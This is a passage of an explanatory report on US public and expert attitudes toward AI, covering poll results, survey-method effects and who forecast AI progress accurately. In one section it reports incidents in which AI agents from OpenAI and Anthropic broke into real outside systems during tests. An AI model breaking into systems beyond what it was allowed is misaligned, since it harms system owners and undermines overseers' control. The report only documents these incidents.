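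Doubts about the government seem to be more about competence. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 36% of voters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 39% in 2023. The three-point change could easily be due to chance, though Draeger treats it as growing doubt. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and few thought either party would handle it better. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government would let companies "do whatever they want".

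Yet about 8 in 10 respondents in the same poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can doubt the government's ability to do this and still want it to try. People who are pessimistic about AI are also more likely to want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

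Trust in science is linked more closely to views of AI's benefits than to views of its risks. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and grouped them by their attitude to science as an institution. Of those who gave science the most authority, 37% thought AI would be highly beneficial for society, compared with 18% of those who gave it the least. The groups were much closer on risk, with 48% of the first and 53% of the second rating AI as highly risky. The difference over benefits is less informative than it looks, because the measure of scientific authority included a belief that science and technology benefit society, and someone who believes that about technology in general will probably believe it about AI.

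### A human suspect

In the September poll, Quinnipiac University asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Humans were the greater concern for 52% of respondents, and AI agents were for 33%. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

Most people who chose, then, saw humans as the main threat. The question did not specify which humans, so respondents could have been thinking of a company director, a foreign army or a scammer who clones a grandson's voice. Only the first has much to do with distrust of those in charge. The answers about companies' motives suggest that many people do distrust the industry, but the 52% should not all count as evidence of that.

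Some people may distrust the humans behind AI because they see AI as a tool. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 42% agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other content, "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. If that were true, a person would be behind any harm that AI caused. But 65% thought these systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, which doesn't fit well with seeing them as tools. Perhaps these respondents meant the companies that make the systems.

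The Quinnipiac question required people to say which danger concerned them more, so those who chose humans could still be very worried about machines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

AI researchers give human wrongdoing similar weight. When O'Donovan and colleagues let them name their greatest worry, malicious use and misuse were the two most common answers, well ahead of losing control of AI. The public and experts therefore don't seem to differ much on this concern, but it limits how far a technical safeguard could reassure either group. Even if a company showed that its model always follows instructions, the model would also follow those of a fraudster or an employer who wanted to spy on staff.

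### Cause or symptom

Distrust of the authorities may lead people to see more risk in a technology. Or people may dislike the technology, and so both see more risk in it and distrust those in charge of it. Richard Eiser, Susan Miles and Lynn Frewer compared these explanations in a 2002 article on food technologies, and their results fitted the second better. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon reached much the same conclusion in 2005 about genetically modified food in Britain.

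A correlation between trust in AI companies and perceived risk cannot by itself show that trust reduces worry. Suppose, for example, that liking AI correlates at 0.6 with trusting AI companies and at −0.7 with seeing AI as risky. If liking AI is the only thing connecting trust to perceived risk, those two will correlate at 0.6 × −0.7 = −0.42. A pollster would find that people who trust the companies worry less, even though raising their trust would not reduce their worry. To check for this, researchers can compare people who like AI equally and see whether those with more trust still perceive less risk. But people may like AI partly because they trust the companies, in which case this comparison would hide some of the effect of trust.

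Dislike of AI cannot fully explain distrust of its developers, because people trust some developers more than others. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, Americans had the most confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI, and the least in Facebook.

The 2024 presidential election came close to a better test, which would be to put someone else in charge and see whether opinion changes. In late 2024, under Joe Biden, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). By August 2026, under Donald Trump, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence barely changed. A growing understanding of AI is unlikely to have moved the parties in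 opposite directions, so this is good evidence that politics affects how people see the technology. But Republicans may have become more confident because Trump promotes AI, without thinking much about who controls it.

The effect also looks limited. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring 2026 survey, 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation. The two groups differed much less on AI itself, with 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expecting it to have a negative impact on the country. If people judged AI mainly by who was in office, Democrats should have been far more pessimistic about it than Republicans.

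The connection between distrust and worry is similarly weak among experts. Those at universities trust AI companies far less than those at private firms do, but they are only slightly less hopeful about AI. Experts who distrust companies may well be more worried, but this comparison is between workplaces, so the connection could be stronger or weaker among individuals.

### After the AI agent break-ins

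If distrust makes people worry, a public failure by AI companies should make them worry more. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluator METR described the incident the following month. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

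The clearest comparison suggests that opinion about AI's effect on daily life did not move. In Quinnipiac University's polls, 55% of Americans said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in September. Answers about the pace of AI development are less useful because they come from different pollsters. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 59% in the January Fox News poll, 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026) and 64% in the October poll reported by Fortune. Comparing October with January could suggest that the incidents had alarmed people, while comparing it with May could suggest that they had reassured them.

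Some signs suggest that people came to see the risks as more serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18–21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry in Britain too. These findings could be consistent with Quinnipiac's. A person who reads about agents breaking into computer systems may become more afraid of a disaster without expecting the AI on her phone to be any worse for her.

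Even if worry did rise, the break-ins may not have been the reason. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and that the company's head, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Polls from later that month cannot separate the effect of the break-ins from that of these warnings.

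Surveys from before Anthropic's disclosures provide a baseline. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey and its summer survey, which ended on 19 July, the share of respondents expecting AI to be bad for the country barely changed, while opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Opinion can therefore change quickly on a visible local issue while people's general view of AI stays the same. Break-ins at distant technology companies may well affect opinion less than a data centre being built nearby.

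People took AI leaders' warnings seriously despite distrusting them. Landymore reports that only 26% of respondents in a September Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. This makes sense if people consider what a speaker has to gain. A company profits when customers believe its product is safe, so people may discount its reassurances, but a warning that the product could be deadly looks like an admission.

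### Distrust with good reasons

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that more trust is the wrong goal, because people should trust only those who deserve it. The Cumbrian farmers, for example, would have been worse informed if they had believed the three-week forecast. Yet companies and officials often treat low trust as a problem to solve by winning people over.

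Some distrust of AI companies seems equally well informed. It is common among university experts and among members of the public who say they know the most about AI. The 2026 incidents also happened during tests that were meant to show the companies, under controlled conditions, what their agents could do. Someone who already doubted the companies' competence could fairly count this as evidence.

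Polls record a much less specific distrust than the farmers had. The farmers doubted particular officials because of particular mistakes, whereas 45% of Americans have no trust at all in "the leaders of AI companies" as a group. Some may have good reasons, but people who distrust every company equally give no company a reason to be more careful than its competitors.

Outside checks could help people tell the companies apart. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. People would still need to trust whoever did the checking, and most voters doubt that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

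## The view that survey methods create part of the difference

In 2024, Pew Research Center found that 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected a positive effect when asked a very similar question in April and May 2026. The experts' figures are almost the same, but the public's differ by 25 points, so the gap between experts and the public is 39 points in the Pew study and about 16 in the other.

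Results like these suggest that part of the gap comes from whom researchers ask and which answers they offer. The gap could still be real even if its size depends on the survey.

### Who counts as an expert

The institute's experts belong to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer regular surveys about the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers wanted prominent people whom policymakers were likely to consult. Other researchers chose their experts by different criteria.

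| Study | Who counted as an expert | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, living in the US | 1,013 from 7,933 invitations |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before journals review it | 4,260 analysed, from 99,516 invitations |
| Bao, Calice and Brossard | Corresponding authors of AI-related articles in the Web of Science, an index of journals | 2,352, a response rate of 8% |
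| Forecasting panel | Highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists | 277 in its second survey |

Pew Research Center drew its experts from conferences that included NeurIPS, a major machine learning research meeting, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. A company's speaker at a trade event could therefore count as an expert alongside a university computer scientist.

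The experts' employers also varied between surveys. Of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% worked in universities or research organizations, and the rest worked in industry or government. The forecasting panel drew much more on think tanks. Of the 277 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 were think-tank researchers, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 were from industry.

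The mix of company and university experts matters more for some questions than for others. In Pew Research Center's survey, company experts were only eight points more likely than university experts to expect AI to be good for the country, so changing the mix could move the combined figure by at most eight points. On trust in AI companies, though, a survey of academics alone would have found experts about as distrustful as the public, while a survey of company staff alone would have found a 20-point gap.

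Most invited experts did not take part. About 13% answered Pew's survey, even though Pew rewrote its invitation after a poor start and offered a $25 gift card. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% of those invited finished it. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, researchers sent about 2,200 invitations, some of them duplicates, to people in the AI industry and ended up with a sample of 27.

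Public surveys have low response rates too. Although 91% of the panel members Pew Research Center invited in 2024 took the survey, the rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or left it. But Pew knows the age, education and other traits of the US population, so it can give more weight to groups that are too small in its sample. As Pew's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* explains, no definitive source describes the make-up of AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted. The survey's margin of error for experts, 3.1 points, doesn't account for the possibility that enthusiasts were more likely to reply.

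Enthusiasts would have to be very overrepresented among the experts who replied to account for the whole gap. For the 7,933 invited experts as a group to be as pessimistic as the public, only about 11% of those who did not reply could have been positive about AI, compared with 56% of those who did. A difference that large is hard to believe, though a smaller one could easily have inflated the 56%.

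### How wording changes the public's answers

Even with a better-designed sample, researchers must still decide what to ask. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five US surveys. Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and the polling firm Ipsos ran the surveys between March and October 2026, with 1,320 to 3,488 adults in each. In all five, more people gave a negative answer about AI than a positive one.

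The size of the difference depended heavily on the question. When Pew asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good. A journalist could therefore cite a sound survey to report that either a tenth or a third of Americans are positive about AI.

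Pew and Quinnipiac got different results partly because Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose. But even among people who took a side, 85% gave the negative answer in Pew's survey, compared with 62% in Quinnipiac's. This may be because people who would have chosen a middle answer lean towards optimism when they have to pick a side. The two questions are also about different things, since someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to be useful at home.

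Wording can also affect trends. Pew found about two concerned people for every excited one in 2021, and more than five by 2026. But in 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that mentioned recognizing speech and pictures. That description may have made AI sound less threatening than the term alone does now, so some of the change could come from the wording.

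Roser left out opt-in polls because they can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Careless answers can cause this kind of error when the true figure is small. If a third of respondents answered a yes-or-no question at random, an opinion that 3% of people held would appear to have about 19% support.

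Opt-in polls can still be useful for tracking changes in opinion if their errors stay about the same from one poll to the next, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether 17% or 42% of the public is optimistic about AI.

### The 25-point difference

The dates of the surveys do not explain the difference between those two figures. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, two months before the institute's survey, 16% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found that the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

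The wording probably doesn't explain much of it either. Both organizations asked about the effect on the United States over 20 years, and both combined "very positive" with "somewhat positive". Pew got almost the same result when it asked about "society" instead.

The answer options could matter more. In Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys, the public was more likely than experts to choose "equally positive and negative" (33% against 23%) or "not sure" (16% against 6%). The institute's article gives only the share of positive answers. The table shows how different options might change Pew's results, with some answers removed on the assumption that the people who gave them would have divided in the same way as everyone else.

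| Answers included | Public positive | Experts positive |
|---|---|---|
| All of Pew's answers | 17% | 56% |
| All except "not sure" | 20% | 60% |
| Only positive and negative | 33% | 79% |
| Forecasting panel's published result | 42% | 57.5% |

Removing "not sure" brings the public's figure only three points closer to 42%. Removing the middle answer as well brings it much closer, and it could reach 42% if people in the middle leaned towards optimism. Based on the February 2026 figures, about 59% of those who chose the middle answer or were unsure would have to switch to a positive answer for that to happen.

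But a forced choice should also have raised the institute's figure for experts, which was almost the same as Pew's. The answer options could therefore explain most of the 25-point difference among the public only if the institute's experts were much less optimistic than Pew's, and this offset the effect of the options. The institute also does not seem to have forced a choice on a related question. When asked whether AI would make people better or worse at difficult decisions, 36.9% of its public group said better and 39% said worse, which leaves about 24% who said neither.

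This leaves recruitment as the most likely explanation. Pew recruits its panel randomly, while the institute's public group consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for a shortage of, say, older women without degrees, but not for differences between older women who enjoy forecasting the future of AI and those who would never join such a panel.

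The institute's superforecasters are a reason to suspect that this matters. The institute chose them for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, not for their work on AI, yet 69.8% expected AI to be good for the country, a larger share than among the AI experts. Perhaps people who like forecasting tend to like technology. Superforecasters may also have studied AI more closely than most people, which would fit the idea that information makes people more hopeful.

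If the institute left out "not sure", recruitment would account for roughly 20 of the 25 points. This estimate is what remains after subtracting the effects of the other explanations, so it could include other influences, such as the questions about AI's future that panel members also answered.

Regular participation could also have made the institute's public group more optimistic. There is little sign that it changed how important they expect AI to be. Among members of the public who answered both surveys, the average forecast for 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies' impact rose from 7.18 to 7.25 in nine months. But the scale doesn't measure whether people expect that impact to be good.

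Pew's 17% is the better estimate for Americans in general. The 42% shows that people who volunteer to think about AI regularly can have views much closer to those of experts, but not whether thinking about AI is the reason.

### A share mistaken for a probability

Experts can misread questions as well. In the original version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, as opposed to "moderate" or "slow" progress. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

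The difference is easiest to see in an equation. Let p be the probability that progress will be rapid. If it is rapid, a share a of the panel will say so, and if it is not, a share b will mistakenly say that it is. The share of the panel that a forecaster should expect to choose "rapid" is then:

s = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of colleagues to recognize it if it happens and 10% to report it wrongly if it doesn't. The share of colleagues they should expect to report rapid progress is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26%. The panellist has answered correctly, but anyone who reads the answer as a probability will overestimate how likely the panellist thinks rapid progress is.

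The published 23% could therefore reflect quite different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress. If panellists expected their colleagues to be unanimous and always right, it would mean a 23% chance. With the error rates in the example, it would mean about 16%. If they expected a fifth of their colleagues to be wrong whether or not progress was rapid, it would mean only 5%.

Even these conversions assume that everyone understood the question. The descriptions of the scenarios filled more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering with a probability. The results probably mix probabilities with predicted shares, and the numbers alone do not show which is which.

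The institute corrected the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The paper now states that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended asking about the panel. He argued that researchers can count its votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. He also argued that each of the paper's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points but recommended asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and then adding questions that researchers can score.

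Bouchard raised another objection that the correction doesn't address. Even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less had no suitable answer, and reading about such robots may have led people to expect more of AI.

The question could also distort comparisons between experts and the public, who both answered it. A member of the public might agree with the panellist above that rapid progress has a 20% chance, but trust the panel less and expect 40% of its members to be wrong whatever happens. The expected share would then be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, or 44%. The two people would seem to disagree about AI, although they disagree only about the panel.

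The choice of experts may matter even more than this confusion. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed its own sample about slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the forecasting panel later took a shorter version of the same survey. In the first sample, the median expert gave the rapid scenario 10% and the median member of the public gave it 19%. In the panel, both medians were 20%.

Economists made up 57% of the experts in the first sample and 23% in the panel, but this doesn't explain the result, because economists' answers also differed between the two samples (10% and 20%). The panel answered in February and early March 2026, while the other survey began in October 2025, so some experts may have had newer information. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals in their panel.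 How researchers choose people within a profession may therefore matter more than which professions they include.

### Different countries and years

Some comparisons between experts and the public combine surveys from different places or times. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, compared researchers worldwide with UK adults surveyed a year earlier. They found such a wide gap in views of AI's benefits that the year between the surveys is unlikely to explain it.

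These mismatches are a bigger problem when two groups appear to agree, as the public in 2020 and scientists in 2022 did about several risks in Bao's data. If the public became more worried between those years, a survey of both groups in 2022 would have found the public more worried than scientists. But Pew also found agreement about bias and inaccurate information when it asked both groups the same questions in the second half of 2024, so the different dates probably did not create all of the agreement.

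### Which findings hold up

The finding that experts are more hopeful than the public holds up well. It appears in American surveys that recruited the public in very different ways, and in the British comparison. The size of the gap is much less certain. Pew's figure of 39 points may be too high if enthusiastic experts were more likely to reply. The institute's figure of 16 points understates the gap between experts and ordinary Americans because its public group is unusually engaged.

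The agreement about several harms is also fairly secure, because different researchers found it using different lists. Claims about how much experts trust AI companies, or whether they expect faster progress than the public does, depend much more on which experts took part.

Part of the gap could still come from differences in age, gender or education between experts and the public. Gender explains little of it, because experts in Pew Research Center's surveys were far more hopeful than members of the public of the same gender. If the public sample had contained the same proportion of men as the expert sample, the hopeful share would have risen from 17% to only about 19%. Researchers could test the effect of education and income by matching each expert with a member of the public who has a similar degree and salary but does not work on AI.

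## Whose forecasts have been more accurate

Lawmakers would have a good reason to defer to AI experts if experts were better than other people at predicting what AI will do. The usual survey questions can't test this, because a prediction that AI will be "positive" for the country over 20 years is too vague to be marked right or wrong. A forecast of a test score in a given year can be checked. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public have made many such forecasts, and enough have come due to show who was closer on at least some subjects.

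### The forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects numerical forecasts every month from 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament on forecasting world events run by a US intelligence research agency. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The institute ties part of the payment to accuracy, which gives participants a reason to report what they believe rather than express their feelings about AI.

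Experts and members of the public forecast what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Each person gave a value that they thought the true figure was equally likely to land above or below. Murphy and colleagues found that the median answer was 18% among experts and 10% among the public. Experts also gave a lower value that they thought the figure had a 75% chance of reaching, and the median of these lower values was 9%. In November 2024 the figure had been about 4%.

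Experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, while the median member of the public said 50%. On average, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press, and the public gave 22%. The two groups' forecasts still overlap a great deal. If one expert and one member of the public were picked at random, the expert would predict faster progress only 16% more often than chance.

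Some members of the public may have given low numbers because they rushed or misread the questions. To check, Murphy and colleagues compared people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who had not. Neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Pessimism without powerful AI

Experts expect more of AI than the public does and are more hopeful about the results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 73% of the panel's experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. But about two thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships.

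Experts expect faster progress in AI than the public does, but they are less worried about it. Much of the public's worry therefore doesn't seem to rest on expecting very capable AI, and many of the harms people name don't require it. A scammer using a cloned voice only has to fool a victim for a few minutes. A program that wrongly rejects job applicants does damage because it works badly, and an employer may replace call centre staff with a chatbot that is worse but cheaper. The benefits experts hope for, such as new medicines, mostly depend on AI working well, so someone who expects mediocre AI has reason to expect many of the harms and few of the benefits.

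Some fears do depend on very capable AI, such as a system escaping human control or replacing most truck drivers. The published figures are also group results, so they don't show whether the people who forecast slow progress are the same people who expect AI to do harm. But they do suggest that many of the public's worries would remain even if it were proved wrong about the speed of progress.

### The 2022 tournament

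Forecasts made before ChatGPT's release have had the most time to be tested. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. Four of these questions concerned tests on which AI did better than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

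| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters, the people with the best record on world events, underestimated it more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same pattern in an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters continued to guess too low. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, made some of the best forecasts, so formal expertise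 was not essential.

Specialists in both AI and climate expected more progress from their technologies than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. Climate experts in the tournament predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Some of the AI experts' advantage may come from enthusiasm for their own field during years when it did unusually well.

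Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This is the best evidence for deferring to experts, though most of the questions were not about AI. Individual experts also failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, so a lawmaker would do better to consult a large group than a single expert.

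### Scoring the panel

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares several of the panel's own forecasts with what has happened since. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, chose which forecasts to include, but he included his failures too.

| Forecast | Experts | Public | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | 50% | 94% in September 2026 |
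| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

The experts were closer on FrontierMath, but AI passed both groups' forecasts about four years early. The experts did no better on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader replied that this was less dramatic than it looked because the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and the four best earlier models had together solved three.

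The second row of the table uses METR's 80% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was just below the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours was on track.

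The half-hour difference between these medians is too small to show who forecasts better. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 3.1 hours could really be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The rate at which horizons double was much more stable. Forecasts of when AI will manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success should separate the groups better. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

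Judging a forecast before its date can also mislead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a likely range of about 15 to 40 hours. In March, after a new model was estimated to reach 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The November estimate used new, harder tasks, so the comparison is loose, but her January forecast now looks fairly accurate.

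A few people expected faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd thinks that the heads of AI companies were also too optimistic, but only a little. He thinks anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Although company heads have an obvious motive to exaggerate, their forecasts of the speed of progress were more accurate than those of most independent experts.

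### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Benchmarks may overstate what AI can do, in which case the public's slower forecasts could be more accurate for ordinary jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The estimated length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success was 33 times the length OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the length Google found. Real tasks are messier than test problems, and few people outside these companies have seen AI attempt either kind.

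The question about work hours is one of the few that measure use directly, and either the public's or the experts' forecast could still prove closer. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, which was another underestimate, as the actual share was 5.7%. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points a year as it did between November 2024 and the end of 2025, it will reach about 13% at the end of 2030, between the public's forecast of 10% and the experts' 18%. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach about 26%, well above both. Both projections are rough, because the starting figure of 4.1% is the midpoint of an estimate that ran from 1.6% to 6.6%.

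### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven major unsolved problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one of them when the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median expert said 60%. A quarter of experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

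Todd reports that AI solved one of the problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November. The answer is therefore yes, though the official score may come late because formal recognition of such results can take years.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a guess of 50% always scores 0.25. The median expert's 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is better than guessing. Experts who said 81% would score about 0.04, and those who said 30% would score 0.49.

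The Brier score doesn't account for how early the answer came. A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year, since 0.94^15 is roughly 0.4. Most experts presumably thought the later years likelier, so they would have given 2026 less than 6%. A single surprise would prove little, but two of the problems were solved within three months, after AI had already beaten the forecasts for the Olympiad and FrontierMath.

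Other experts' forecasts were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd himself had given the panel's question a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". Experts disagreed so much in 2025 that a lawmaker who wanted to defer to them would have had to choose which ones to believe.

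### Forecasts of harm

These results suggest that experts have predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than the public, though most experts also underestimated it. The results provide very little evidence about how much harm AI will do, because few forecasts about harm can be checked yet.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* comes closest to a test, scoring 421 people's forecasts for that year. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less, so the survey can show how well insiders did but not whether they were more accurate than the public. The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and fairly close on most other benchmarks. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity,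 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, although these odds implied that only one or two would.

Forecasters were wrong about weapons because they doubted that AI could give much help to someone with only basic training. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated this help. Experts can evidently be too relaxed about a danger as well as too alarmed. But OpenAI's rating is the company's own judgment of what its model could help a person do, and it can rise without anyone being hurt.

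The same forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. People who spend much of their time thinking about AI seem to have overestimated how much it concerns everyone else.

Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment by now, and that it hasn't had one. Members of the public who expect fewer jobs could still be right, since they were asked about the next 20 years.

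Accuracy about AI capabilities also doesn't establish accuracy about danger. In the 2022 tournament, people's scores on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the various threats to humanity were. The most accurate forecasters were as divided about those threats as the least accurate. Similarly, Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were no better at predicting 2025 than people who expected this later.

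### What would settle the matter

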